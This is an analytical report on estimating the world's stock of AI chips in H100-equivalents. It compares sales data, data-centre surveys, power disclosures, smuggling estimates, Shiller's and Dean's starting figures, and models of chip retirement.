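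Other sites are harder to estimate. According to manufacturers' specifications, the true cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate. Where Epoch AI had other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value, but the team had tuned the model partly on those same references. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. The model's first estimate for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too high for a building of its size, because the team had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers.

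The next step is to convert power into chips, and the result depends heavily on the type of chip. According to Epoch AI, Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power of any known site in late November 2026, at 1,037 MW, but only 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2 had 1.11 million H100e on 946 MW. When the type of chip is undisclosed, Epoch AI infers it from its estimates of what the owner bought about a quarter earlier. Those estimates draw on the sales data, so the survey is not a fully independent test of the sales count.

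The coverage figure is even less independent, because Epoch AI calculates it by dividing the computing power at the surveyed sites by a world total based on chip sales. If that total were 25% too high, the true coverage would be about 58% instead of 46%, but the satellite images would look the same. The computing power at the surveyed sites would exceed the true world total only if the sales-based total were more than double the true one.

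Surveys are better at revealing undercounts than overcounts, especially for a single company. If satellite images showed room for more Trainium chips at Amazon than the sales data indicated, the sales figure would probably have to rise. Surveys did not reveal Epoch AI's original overestimate for Trainium2 because it came mostly from guessing how many chips Amazon had outside its two large campuses.

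Much of the missing half is probably in places where the method works badly. Data centres below 100 MW attract little attention, but together they could hold many chips. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling, yet one can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips. Epoch AI also leaves out most sites that opened before 2024. China is another gap. Only three of the 86 sites were Chinese, according to Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts Epoch AI's data.

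### From OpenAI's power capacity to its chips

A company that discloses its total capacity spares outsiders the search for buildings. OpenAI is the only leading AI developer to have done so over several years, and it gave the figures in units of power: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and an estimated 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this power into chips using the power of a typical server, divided by the number of GPUs in it, plus about 14% for the other computing equipment in the building. Combining those inputs with each chip's H100e rating gives the computing power per megawatt:

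| GPU | Server power per GPU | IT power per GPU | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 813 W | 926 W | 345 |
| H100 and H200 | 1,275 W | 1,454 W | 690 |
| B200 in an NVL72 rack | 1,833 W | 2,090 W | 1,210 |
| B300 in an NVL72 rack | 1,944 W | 2,216 W | 1,140 |

OpenAI's 1.9 GW would have amounted to about 1.3 million H100e if it had used only H100s, or 2.3 million if it had used only B200s. Its fleet was a mixture, because OpenAI mostly rents chips on multi-year contracts and keeps the old ones as it adds new ones. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched Nvidia's sales mix after a short delay. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

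OpenAI didn't say whether its gigawatt figures meant IT power or the power of whole facilities, including cooling. Epoch AI gives IT power a 90% probability. If the figures cover whole facilities, the fleet could be as small as about a million H100e. OpenAI's spending supports the larger estimate, which assumes IT power. It reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and dividing its rate of spending at the end of the year by rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, when power gives 384,000 H100e and spending gives 506,000, although their ranges overlap.

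The spending method uses neither the power disclosure nor the sales database, so its agreement with the power method is good evidence about the size of OpenAI's fleet, but weaker evidence about the world total. OpenAI's fleet is 13% of the 13.2 million H100e that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. Nvidia told investors that one "AI research and deployment company", almost certainly OpenAI, contributed a "meaningful amount" of its revenue for the year to January 2026 by renting from Nvidia's customers. That wording is consistent with a share of 13%, but also with 26%, the share if Nvidia's true total were half as large.

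Including other developers' fleets raises the minimum estimate of the total stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for the end of 2025 of 1.58 million H100e for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. With OpenAI, the estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million. But the estimates for Google and Meta start from sales data on the chips those companies bought, so they can't be used to test that data.

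The other three fleets total about 3.5 million H100e, less than a fifth of the sales total. SpaceXAI's is the best documented, because company statements give chip counts for most of it: 200,000 Hoppers and 30,000 Blackwells at Colossus 1, and 110,000 Blackwells in the first phase of Colossus 2. Anthropic's is the least certain, because the estimate is based on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. But Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference, or OpenAI could have overestimated Anthropic's capacity.

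### Chips sold but not yet running

These fleets consist of chips in operation, whereas the sales count includes chips that data-centre operators haven't installed yet. Epoch AI assumes that chips start operating between half a quarter and two quarters after they are sold. Direct evidence of this delay is scarce, and the best is still CoreWeave's disclosures about its own installation times.

The number of chips waiting depends on growth as well as on the delay. If the stock grows by a factor of *g* each year and every chip waits *d* years, then:

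share of chips running = *g*^(−*d*)

A large gap between chips sold and chips running is normal in a fast-growing industry. When the stock triples every year, a one-quarter delay between sale and operation means that 76% of all chips sold are running, and a two-quarter delay means that 58% are. If the stock grew by only 30% a year, a one-quarter delay would leave 94% running. Epoch AI estimates that 3.4 million of the 5.0 million H100e Google owned at the end of 2025 were in operation.

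Using a single average delay can misstate how many chips are running when some wait much longer than others. Epoch AI gives the example of an industry in which two-thirds of chips sit in storage for a year and the rest are put to use almost immediately. The world stock grew from about 7 million to 20 million H100e during 2025. A uniform one-year delay would leave 7 million running at the end of the year, while the uneven delay would leave about 11 million, because a third of the chips added that year would already be in use.

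Technical faults can also hold up a whole generation of chips. In early 2025, many Blackwell racks reportedly stood unused for months after delivery because of overheating. Epoch AI argues that such a backlog can't grow forever, because customers will eventually stop buying chips they can't install. Strong sales in one year are therefore some evidence that few chips were left uninstalled the year before. But buyers may stockpile chips for a while to secure supply, and governments can also keep chips from reaching buyers. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, November 2026) reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage there. Those chips have roughly as much computing power as SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025.

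### Comparing chips with electricity

The stock can also be checked against electricity use, because every chip has a rated power. Epoch AI estimated that the first 15 million H100e would need over 10 GW for the chips alone, or about 700 W each, which is the H100's rating. At the same ratio, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would need about 13 GW. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because newer chips do more computation per watt.

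Processors, memory, networking and power conversion raise IT power to between 1.7 and 2.1 times that of the chips alone. Doubling the chips' 13 GW therefore gives about 26 GW of IT power for all the chips sold, or about 21 GW if a fifth of them were not yet running. Cooling and other building equipment add another 20% to 40%.

Epoch AI's survey had found 15.1 GW of IT power at 96 sites by late November 2026, or 19.6 GW including cooling and other building equipment. Those sites could hold 14 million H100e at OpenAI's 2025 average of about 920 H100e per megawatt, or 18 million if they all used B200s. The survey is eleven months too late to test the 2025 stock directly, but it makes a total in the tens of millions physically plausible, since these sites alone have enough power for most of 20 million H100e.

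This comparison can reveal only large errors. A forecaster who mistook Nvidia's 6 million Blackwell dies for 6 million complete GPUs would overcount by 3 million. The extra GPUs would need 6.3 GW of IT power, more than three times OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025, which is a large enough gap to need explaining. A 10% error in the total would change the power requirement by only 2.6 GW, which is less than the uncertainty about overheads.

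The result also depends on which measure of power is used. Data centres typically consume 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, so comparing the chips' peak power with electricity bills would wrongly suggest that too many chips had been counted. Using announced capacity would wrongly suggest that too few had been counted, because it can far exceed the capacity in use. Air Street Press counts 26 GW of computing capacity that OpenAI had contracted for by mid-2026, nearly fourteen times what it was using at the end of 2025.

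### Customs records and smuggled chips

Epoch AI combined customs records with data on domestic production and estimated that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips.

Trade data are a poor basis for a world total because customs codes don't separate AI chips from other computer hardware. The three codes the Federal Reserve used include ordinary servers and parts and omit some AI products. World imports under these codes roughly doubled between January 2022 and July 2025, while the computing power on Epoch AI's list of AI supercomputers grew more than 25-fold. A component can also be counted twice if it goes from Taiwan to Mexico for assembly and then to the United States inside a server.

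Countries classify the same shipments differently. For June 2025, Taiwan recorded about 10% more exports to the United States under the three codes than the United States recorded as imports from Taiwan. Under one of the codes, Taiwan's figure was ten times the American figure.

Some mismatches may reflect smuggling. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, so exporters have a reason to hide such shipments. The gap suggests smuggling but does not prove it, because honestly reported trade figures also differ considerably.

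Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling through the end of 2025 in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that about 282,000 H100e left legal supply chains. Nearly 90% of this was in two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a central estimate of 530,000 H100e.

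The other method multiplies the number of black-market sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The central estimate is 700,000 H100e, which includes an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman. Combining the two methods gives 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

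The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows what fraction of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's range is 10% to 80%. Earlier estimates from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk overlap with Epoch AI's, but this agreement is weak support because ChinaTalk built on the Center's figures and Epoch AI borrowed much of the Center's model of the black market. Technical methods for verifying a chip's location could provide better evidence, and Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, describes growing interest in them among American policymakers.

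Smuggling greatly affects estimates of where chips are and who owns them, but it has little or no effect on the world total. Nvidia recorded revenue when it sold the smuggled chips to their first buyer, such as a server maker or a cloud company in Southeast Asia, so the sales count already includes them, but under the wrong owner or country. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese figures, so those figures are too low and some other buyer's are presumably too high.

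China had obtained roughly 1.2 million H100e legally or from its own factories by the end of 2025. Adding smuggled chips brings its share of the world's 20 million H100e to 7% on the low estimate and 14% on the high one. The world total does not change, because it is based on sales and already includes the smuggled chips. Adding them again would overstate it by only about 3% at the central estimate. The total of working chips would be slightly lower if smugglers damaged some or left them in storage. Chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia are not counted as smuggled, since renting them is generally legal and the chips are in Malaysia.

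## Why starting figures for 2025 may leave out earlier purchases

Shiller's projection of digital minds takes the chips sold in 2025 as its starting stock, so it leaves out the roughly 7 million H100e sold in earlier years. Shiller acknowledges the omission but expects it to make little difference. That is right for 2030 and beyond, but not for the first year or two.

### From 3.5 million Blackwells to 1.3 × 10^22

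Shiller's estimate of the world's yearly supply begins with one number from Nvidia and takes four steps:

1. Nvidia had announced sales of more than 3.5 million Blackwell chips, enough to use up its capacity for a year.
2. Shiller assumes that Blackwells made up 75% of Nvidia's capacity and that Nvidia supplied 80% of the world's AI computing power. Together, these shares make Blackwells 60% of world output.
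3. World output was therefore equivalent to 3.5 ÷ 0.6 = 5.8 million Blackwells, which Shiller rounds to about 5 million.
4. At a Blackwell's peak speed, that many chips provide roughly 10^22 FLOP/s.

All the scenarios in the projection then start at 1.30 × 10^22 in 2025. Shiller doesn't explain the change from 10^22 to 1.3 × 10^22 and never names a number format, but a table of chip speeds in the same report allows a good guess. Multiplying the unrounded 5.83 million chips by the listed speeds of the B200 gives three candidates:

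| Format | B200 speed listed by Shiller (FLOP/s) | Speed of 5.83 million chips (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 9 × 10^15 | 5.25 × 10^22 |
| 16-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 2.63 × 10^22 |
| TF32 | 2.2 × 10^15 | 1.28 × 10^22 |

The only match is TF32, an Nvidia format that takes up 32 bits in memory but multiplies at lower precision. Forecasters rarely use it to measure a stock of computing power. The table's speeds also seem to assume sparse arithmetic, since it lists the H100 at 4 × 10^15 8-bit operations a second, twice its dense speed. Sparsity doubles a chip's rated speed and TF32 halves it relative to 16-bit numbers, so the two cancel out, and the table's 2.2 × 10^15 is almost exactly the B200's dense 16-bit speed. The starting figure can therefore be read as dense 16-bit operations, which makes it equivalent to about 13 million H100s.

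That is close to Epoch AI's figure for sales in 2025, but partly by luck, because one of Shiller's assumptions was too low and the other too high. In Epoch AI's January 2026 table, Blackwells provided 88% of the computing power that Nvidia sold in 2025, compared with Shiller's 75%. Nvidia's share of the world's sales that year was about 63% after the later correction for Trainium2, compared with Shiller's 80%. Multiplying 88% by 63% gives roughly 56%, close to Shiller's 60%.

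The figure of 3.5 million chips is reasonable for the year, because Nvidia had shipped 3 million complete Blackwells outside China by October 2025. This holds even if Nvidia was counting dies in its announcement, as it did on Huang's slide, in which case the announcement covered only 1.75 million complete chips.

### How much the earlier chips add

In a note to the projection table, Shiller explains that the starting figures leave out capacity built up over the past several years. Shiller argues that including it would probably not "radically change the results", because the GPU market has been growing so quickly.

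The omission is easy to see in the scenario where chip production never grows. The total for 2030 is 7.80 × 10^22, exactly six times the starting figure. Six years of production at the 2025 rate, from 2025 through 2030, would give that total if the world had owned no AI chips before 2025.

Fast growth does make past sales small compared with present ones. Suppose that annual additions grow by a factor *g* every year and that the latest year's additions are *A*. The year before, additions were *A*/*g*, the year before that *A*/*g*², and so on. Adding up all the years gives:

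stock = *A* + *A*/*g* + *A*/*g*² + … = *A* × *g*/(*g* − 1)

If yearly additions grow by a factor of *g* each year and reach *A* in the latest year, the chips from earlier years amount to *A*/(*g* − 1), or 1/*g* of the whole stock. For example, if additions double every year, half of the stock is more than a year old.

Shiller cites an estimate that Nvidia's capacity to supply leading chips doubled every ten months, or grew by a factor of 2.3 a year. At that rate, the whole stock is 1.77 times the latest year's additions, so a starting figure that counts only those additions would omit earlier chips equal to 77% of it. Epoch AI estimates that sales of all AI chips grew faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year from 2022. At that rate, the stock would be 1.43 times the latest year's additions.

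| Growth factor | Stock ÷ latest year's additions | Share of stock from the latest year | Share from the latest two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.33 | 23% | 41% |
| 2.3 | 1.77 | 57% | 81% |
| 2.5 | 1.67 | 60% | 84% |
| 3.3 | 1.43 | 70% | 91% |

The actual ratio of stock to 2025 additions was about 20 ÷ 13 = 1.54 at the end of the year. The formula gives a different ratio because it assumes a constant growth rate. Epoch AI's figures show additions growing about fourfold in 2024 and about two and a half times in 2025. A forecaster who knew only the 2025 growth factor would calculate a stock of 1.67 × 13 = 21.7 million H100e, which is too high. Because additions grew faster in 2024, there were fewer old chips than steady growth at the 2025 rate would have left.

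Epoch AI uses an argument similar to Shiller's to justify starting its data in 2022. It says the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. In its data, sales in 2024 and 2025 account for about 92% of the total at the end of 2025, but sales in 2025 alone account for only 65%. The argument therefore justifies leaving out chips bought before 2024, but not those bought in 2024.

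Adding the missing 7 million H100 equivalents (0.7 × 10^22 operations a second at 16 bits) would raise Shiller's starting figure to 2.0 × 10^22.

### When the error fades and when it lasts

The effect on later years depends on what a forecaster does with the starting figure. Shiller adds each year's new chips to those already in use. The missing chips then remain a fixed quantity while the total grows around them. If 7 million H100e are missing, 13 million were sold in 2025 and additions grow by a factor *g*, the true total *n* years after 2025 is:

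7 + 13 × (1 + *g* + *g*² + … + *g*^*n*) million H100e

The missing 7 million make up a shrinking share of this total:

| End of year | No growth in additions | Growth factor 1.3 | Growth factor 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| 2026 | 21% | 19% | 13% |
| 2027 | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| 2028 | 12% | 8% | 2% |
| 2030 | 8% | 4% | 0.3% |

Even with no growth, the omission falls below a tenth of the total by 2030. These percentages assume that no chips wear out. Counting retirements would lower them further, because the missing chips are the oldest and would be among the first retired.

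The omission has little effect on the final estimates in one of Shiller's calculations. Shiller assumes that digital minds use 0.01% of the world's AI computing power and that each mind needs 1.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, roughly what it takes to run Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, at 100 tokens a second. For 2025, this gives 0.93 million minds without the missing chips and 1.42 million with them, a difference of about 50%. For 2030, in the moderate growth scenario, the results are 44.0 million and 44.5 million, a difference of about 1%. That difference is tiny compared with other uncertainties, such as the share of computing power used by digital minds, which Shiller varies from 0.001% to 10%, a factor of 10,000.

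Leaving out earlier purchases overstates growth after 2025. In the moderate scenario, computing power grows 47-fold from 2025 to 2030, or by a factor of 2.16 a year. With the missing chips included in both years, it grows about 31-fold, or by a factor of 2.0 a year. Raising the starting figure to 2.0 × 10^22 but keeping the 47-fold growth would therefore overestimate the 2030 total by about half. The correction is to add 0.7 × 10^22 to every year's total, less any chips retired by then.

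A different error arises when a forecaster multiplies the starting stock itself by a growth factor:

stock after *n* years = starting stock × (growth factor)^*n*

In this kind of projection, a percentage error in the starting figure stays the same every year. Starting from 13 million H100e instead of 20 million makes every later total 35% too low. With an annual growth factor of 2.5, the projection for 2028 would be 203 million H100e instead of 313 million. If annual additions grew at the same rate, 203 million would be the additions for 2028 alone, not the total stock.

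At a constant growth rate, a forecast that stays too low by the same percentage reaches each total late by the same amount of time. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a forecast that starts at 13 million instead of 20 million takes ln(20/13) ÷ ln(2.5) = 0.47 years to reach 20 million, so it reaches each later total less than six months late. That is a modest error compared with the uncertainty about growth when estimating, for example, when the world's chips could first support a billion AI agents. The delay is longer when growth is slower, reaching 1.6 years if the stock grows 1.3-fold a year.

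Misreading the number format also causes an error that persists in both kinds of projection. A reader who took 1.3 × 10^22 to mean 8-bit operations would halve the starting stock in H100e. Shiller's later additions are multiples of the first year's, so every later total would also be half its proper size. For 2030 and beyond, the unstated format therefore causes more confusion than the missing chips.

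### Comparing starting figures

Forecasts that do include earlier purchases can still disagree about how many there were. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, estimated the world's stock for *AI 2027*, a scenario describing how AI might develop over the following few years. Dean's estimates for 2023 are far above the totals from Epoch AI's sales data, but the two come together within about a year. The table gives the figures in millions of H100e:

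| Date or period | Dean | Epoch AI | Shiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of 2023 | 4.0 | 1.6 | |
| Stock at the end of 2024 | 8.5 | 6.9 | |
| Stock in March 2025 | 10 | 9.6 | |
| Additions during 2025 | 11 (forecast) | 13 | 13 |
| Stock at the end of 2025 | 18 (forecast) | 20 | 13 (additions only) |

The Epoch AI stocks up to March 2025 are sums of the rows in its January 2026 table, while its figures for the whole of 2025 include later revisions. The sum for the end of 2024 is 6.88 million. It falls to about 6.7 million using Epoch AI's newer estimate that Amazon received about 300,000 Trainium2 chips in 2024, rather than the 500,000 in the January table.

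At the end of 2023, the larger of the two stocks is 2.4 million H100e above the smaller, or two and a half times its size. Dean estimates that the world produced 2 million H100e in 2023, of which Nvidia made 1.2 million, and that most of the rest were Google's TPUs. The other 2 million H100e in the larger stock must therefore date from before 2023.

| Part of the stock at the end of 2023 | Dean | Epoch AI | Difference |
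|---|---|---|---|
| Chips from before 2023 | 2.0 million | 0.3 million | 1.7 million |
| Nvidia chips from 2023 | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | 0.1 million |
| Other chips from 2023 | 0.8 million | 0.2 million | 0.6 million |

The two estimates nearly agree about Nvidia's sales in 2023. Most of the gap comes from older chips. Epoch AI's Nvidia data begin at the end of January 2022 and its Google data at the end of October 2022, so its total leaves out earlier purchases. Including them would raise the total, but probably by much less than 1.7 million.

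Nvidia's leading chip before the H100 was the A100, which counts as 0.32 H100e. Filling the gap would take about 5.4 million A100s, on top of the roughly 730,000 (including the version for China) that Epoch AI's table shows for 2022. At Epoch AI's price of $12,000 each, the extra chips would have cost about $65 billion. Nvidia's data-centre computing revenue was $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023, and the A100 had been on sale only since June 2020.

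Early TPUs are an even less likely explanation. The TPU v4 counts as about 0.14 H100e, so it would take more than 12 million of them to fill the gap. Epoch AI's table shows about 260,000 from late 2022 until production ended in 2023. The older TPU v3 counts as only 0.06 H100e. You et al. removed it from their 2022 estimates in January 2026, but even a million TPU v3s would have added just 62,000 H100e.

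TPUs explain most of the disagreement about production in 2023. Dean attributes 0.8 million H100e to companies other than Nvidia, about four times Epoch AI's estimate for Google. Epoch AI has no 2023 figures for Amazon, AMD or Huawei, so their chips could account for some of the difference.

The two sources also define an H100-equivalent differently. Dean uses total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number. For most chips, this gives the same ratio to an H100 as Epoch AI's count of 8-bit operations, because halving the bits doubles the speed. The TPU v4 is an exception because it runs no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so it counts for twice as much on Dean's measure. But counting every TPU v4 in Epoch AI's table twice would add less than 40,000 H100e to the total for the end of 2023.

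Dean's definition also requires a processing performance of at least 4,000, about a quarter of the H100's 15,800. This requirement has the opposite effect. A strict reading would exclude the TPU v5e, which has about a fifth of an H100's computing power and contributes about 160,000 H100e to Epoch AI's count through 2023. Using Dean's definition for both sources would therefore widen the gap slightly.

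Dean's figure for 2023 is probably too high, mainly because it includes more old chips than Nvidia and Google could plausibly have sold. Dean describes the point estimates for that date as uncertain and supports them partly with an earlier Epoch AI report. That report covered holdings in early 2024. It gave Google and Amazon between 0.4 million and 1.4 million H100e apiece, and Meta and Microsoft between 0.15 million and 0.6 million apiece. Together, the four companies' ranges add up to 1.1 million to 4.0 million. Epoch AI's later count for the whole world, 1.6 million, is near the bottom of that range, even though it covers many more buyers. Part of the gap between Dean's figure and Epoch AI's later count therefore reflects a change in Epoch AI's own estimates.

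The gap between the two estimates closed quickly because new sales soon outweighed old ones and Epoch AI's figures for new sales are higher. Dean's stock was 2.5 times Epoch AI's at the end of 2023, 1.2 times a year later and only 4% higher in March 2025. An error in the number of old chips also has little effect on Dean's detailed projection, which builds the stock up from yearly production. An excess of 2.4 million would be about 2% of the 100 million H100e that Dean projects for the end of 2027. But Dean also summarises the projection as 10 million H100e growing by a factor of 2.25 a year. If those 10 million included the same excess, extrapolating from the summary would make the excess grow at the same rate, so it would still be 24% of the projected total in 2027.

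### Chips missing from the sales data

Epoch AI's total leaves out several groups of chips, and the Nvidia chips sold before 2022 are probably among the least important. Even if sales in 2020 and 2021 had each matched the 0.28 million H100e recorded for 2022, they would add less than 3% to the stock at the end of 2025.

The figures for AMD, Amazon and Huawei start only in 2024. Epoch AI doesn't correct for their earlier sales because it estimates that these companies accounted for less than 10% of total production as of the first quarter of 2024, and less before that. In its January table, however, they account for 232,000 of the 925,000 H100e sold in that quarter, or 25%. The two figures are compatible if the 10% refers to all production since 2022, but that total leaves out whatever the three companies sold before 2024.

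If they had also supplied a quarter of the computing power sold in 2023, Epoch AI's count would omit about 0.4 million H100e, or 2% of the stock at the end of 2025. The true share was probably lower, because more than half of the 232,000 came from Amazon, whose Trainium2 figures Epoch AI later reduced.

Some chip designers don't appear in the data for any year. Epoch AI believes that together they account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. It bases this on limited research into individual companies and on industry estimates of who buys high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. It also reasons that people in the field would have heard more about any company selling as many chips as AMD.

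- Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its own MTIA chips. Most were probably older models with a small fraction of an H100's computing power. If there were 500,000 and each had a fifth of that power, they would add 0.1 million H100e.
- Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, each roughly equal to an H100 on paper. It had missed a much smaller sales target in 2024 and wrote off $361 million of Gaudi-related inventory in mid-2025, so it probably fell short again. Reaching the full target would have added at most 0.25 million H100e.
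- Groq, a start-up whose chips respond especially quickly, told investors to expect $500 million of revenue in 2025. At the B200's price per unit of computing power, that would buy about 34,000 H100e.
- Microsoft has deployed some of its own Maia chips, and the start-ups Cerebras and SambaNova sell accelerators too, but Epoch AI found little public information on how many.

Meta, Intel and Groq together account for less than 0.4 million H100e, or about 2% of the stock. For all the untracked designers to reach 10%, Microsoft, Cerebras, SambaNova and any smaller companies would have to account for well over 1.5 million H100e, more than AMD had sold. The 10% limit therefore looks high for 2025.

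Leaving out a chip designer causes a different kind of error from leaving out a year, because the designer keeps selling chips. If the untracked companies' sales grow as fast as everyone else's, their chips will make up the same share of the stock in 2030 as in 2025. If their sales grow faster, the error will increase. Shiller's method avoids this problem in principle because it scales Nvidia's output up to a world total, but the result depends on knowing Nvidia's market share.

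Nvidia's lower-grade data-centre cards, such as the L40, are only partly missing from the starting figures. Nvidia's accounts still include the revenue from them, and Epoch AI's model counts that revenue as spending on H100s. This misstates how much computing power the money bought, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

The 2025 figures leave out consumer graphics cards. Gamers buy most of these cards, but some people use them to run or train AI models. The omission is reasonable in a count of data-centre accelerators, but it matters more when estimating how many AI systems the world could run. Shiller notes that projections based on data-centre GPUs probably understate total capacity for this reason, especially if most digital minds run on their users' own devices. But a card in someone's home may sit idle for most of the day, while a data centre can share its chips among many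 users. Shiller therefore expects data-centre chips to provide most of the computing power that digital minds use, even if they make up only a fraction of what exists.

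## How long chips last and how retirements change the total

Some chips fail and owners replace others, so the world has bought more AI computing power than it still uses. The gap was small at the end of 2025. Even if 30% of the stock had retired every year, about 17.5 million of the 20 million H100e ever sold would have remained. At 10% a year, which is closer to what the failure data suggest, about 19 million would have. The gap would become much larger if sales stopped growing, because the stock would then level off at a size that depends on how long chips last.

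### Two models of retirement

The simplest model removes the same share of the stock every year:

S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + A(t+1)

Here S is the stock at the end of a year, A is the computing power added during the year and d is the retirement rate. If d is 0.2, a fifth of the chips in use at the start of a year are retired by its end, whatever their age, so the model suits random failures. The average life is 1/d, or five years, but about a tenth of chips last more than ten.

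The other model gives every chip the same service life of L years, so the stock is the sum of the last L years of additions:

S(t) = A(t) + A(t−1) + … + A(t−L+1)

It suits owners who replace their equipment on a schedule. The table shows the results of both models for the same additions, in millions of H100e. The additions up to 2025 are rounded from Epoch AI's sales data. From 2026 they stay at 13 million a year, only as an illustration.

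| End of year | Additions | Total ever sold | Stock, d = 0.2 | Stock, d = 0.3 | Stock, L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.6 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| 2025 | 13.0 | 20.0 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| 2026 | 13.0 | 33.0 | 27.6 | 25.3 | 33.0 |
| 2028 | 13.0 | 59.0 | 41.1 | 34.5 | 57.4 |
| 2030 | 13.0 | 85.0 | 49.7 | 39.0 | 65.0 |
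| 2035 | 13.0 | 150.0 | 60.0 | 42.6 | 65.0 |

In 2025, cumulative sales overstate the working stock by 14% at most. By 2035 they are between 2.3 and 3.5 times too high.

Retirements hardly affect a fast-growing stock because most of its chips are new. If additions have grown by a factor *g* every year for a long time, the share of all computing power ever sold that is still in use is:

- with a constant retirement rate, (*g* − 1) ÷ (*g* − 1 + d)
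- with a fixed service life, 1 − *g*^(−L)

| Growth factor of additions | d = 0.2 | d = 0.3 | L = 5 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 88% | 83% | 99% | 94% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 63% | 87% | 70% |
| 1.1 | 33% | 25% | 38% | 25% |

The top row is closest to the recent growth in quarterly sales, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts at about 2.5× a year since 2024. A retirement rate of 0.2 a year and a fixed service life of five years give the same average life, but the constant rate removes more computing power because it also retires some chips that are only a year old.

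An older Epoch AI estimate, which covers only Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, shows how growth reduces old chips' share of the total. Volta GPUs, the generation that includes the V100, fell from 96% of the total in early 2020 to 2% at the end of 2024, even though their combined computing power rose from 6.4 × 10^19 to 8.1 × 10^19 operations per second at 16 bits.

That estimate is a compromise between the two models. It assumes that chips last five years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. When Epoch AI changed the average to three or nine years, the stock still grew 2.3-fold a year. The total for the end of 2024 was 3 × 10^21 with the three-year average and 4 × 10^21 with the nine-year average. Epoch AI calls these results highly similar, but they are rounded to one digit, so the three-year average could have lowered the total by anything from 10% to 35% compared with the central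 estimate of 3.9 × 10^21.

### Failure, replacement and accounting life

People who disagree about how long a chip lasts are often talking about different things. A chip's physical life ends when it breaks and nobody can repair it. Its economic life ends when the owner has a better use for the money, power or space it takes up. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner spreads its cost in the accounts. Only the end of a chip's physical or economic life can reduce the stock.

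Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is a clear case of economic retirement. Wang, Oral and colleagues note in *Learning from Five-year Resource-Utilization Data of Titan System* that it was still the world's twelfth-fastest computer when the laboratory shut it down in August 2019. Its successor, Summit, was about seven times as fast. All of Titan's GPUs were retired on the same day, nearly seven years after it opened, much as the fixed-life model assumes.

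Whether an owner should replace a working AI chip depends largely on whether power is scarce. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, a price that Shiller uses, the electricity to run one H100e for a year costs about $5,100 on A100s and $1,400 on B200s, including power for the rest of their servers. A B200 costs about $14,600 per H100e to buy, so the electricity savings would take about four years to cover the purchase, or eight if electricity cost half as much. An owner with spare power should therefore usually keep the A100s and buy B200s as well. If the site has no spare power, the A100s use power that could run B200s, which provide about 3.5 times as much computing power per megawatt.

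A chip removed from a data centre can remain in the world's stock if its owner sells it. Surveys of data centres may therefore count the same chip twice, at two different sites. Epoch AI expects the effect to be small. If owners kept GPUs for three years before selling them, second-hand chips would make up less than a twelfth of the total (1 ÷ 2.3³). Sales-based counts avoid the problem by including only each chip's first sale.

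Chips also stop training the largest models long before they stop being useful. Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, meaning one of the ten largest models by training computation when it came out. The median was 3.9 years for five designs starting with the V100, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. For seven earlier designs, the median was 2.6 years. Chips move to other work after this period, so a forecaster who used 3.9 years as a service life would retire many of them too early.

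Experts quoted in CNN's *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) gave a shorter range of 18 months to three years for training large language models, followed by several more years of less demanding work. Part of the difference may come from how Epoch AI measures a chip's life. It counts from the release of the design, but many buyers receive their chips a year or more later. The count ends when a model is published, which may be months after training ends.

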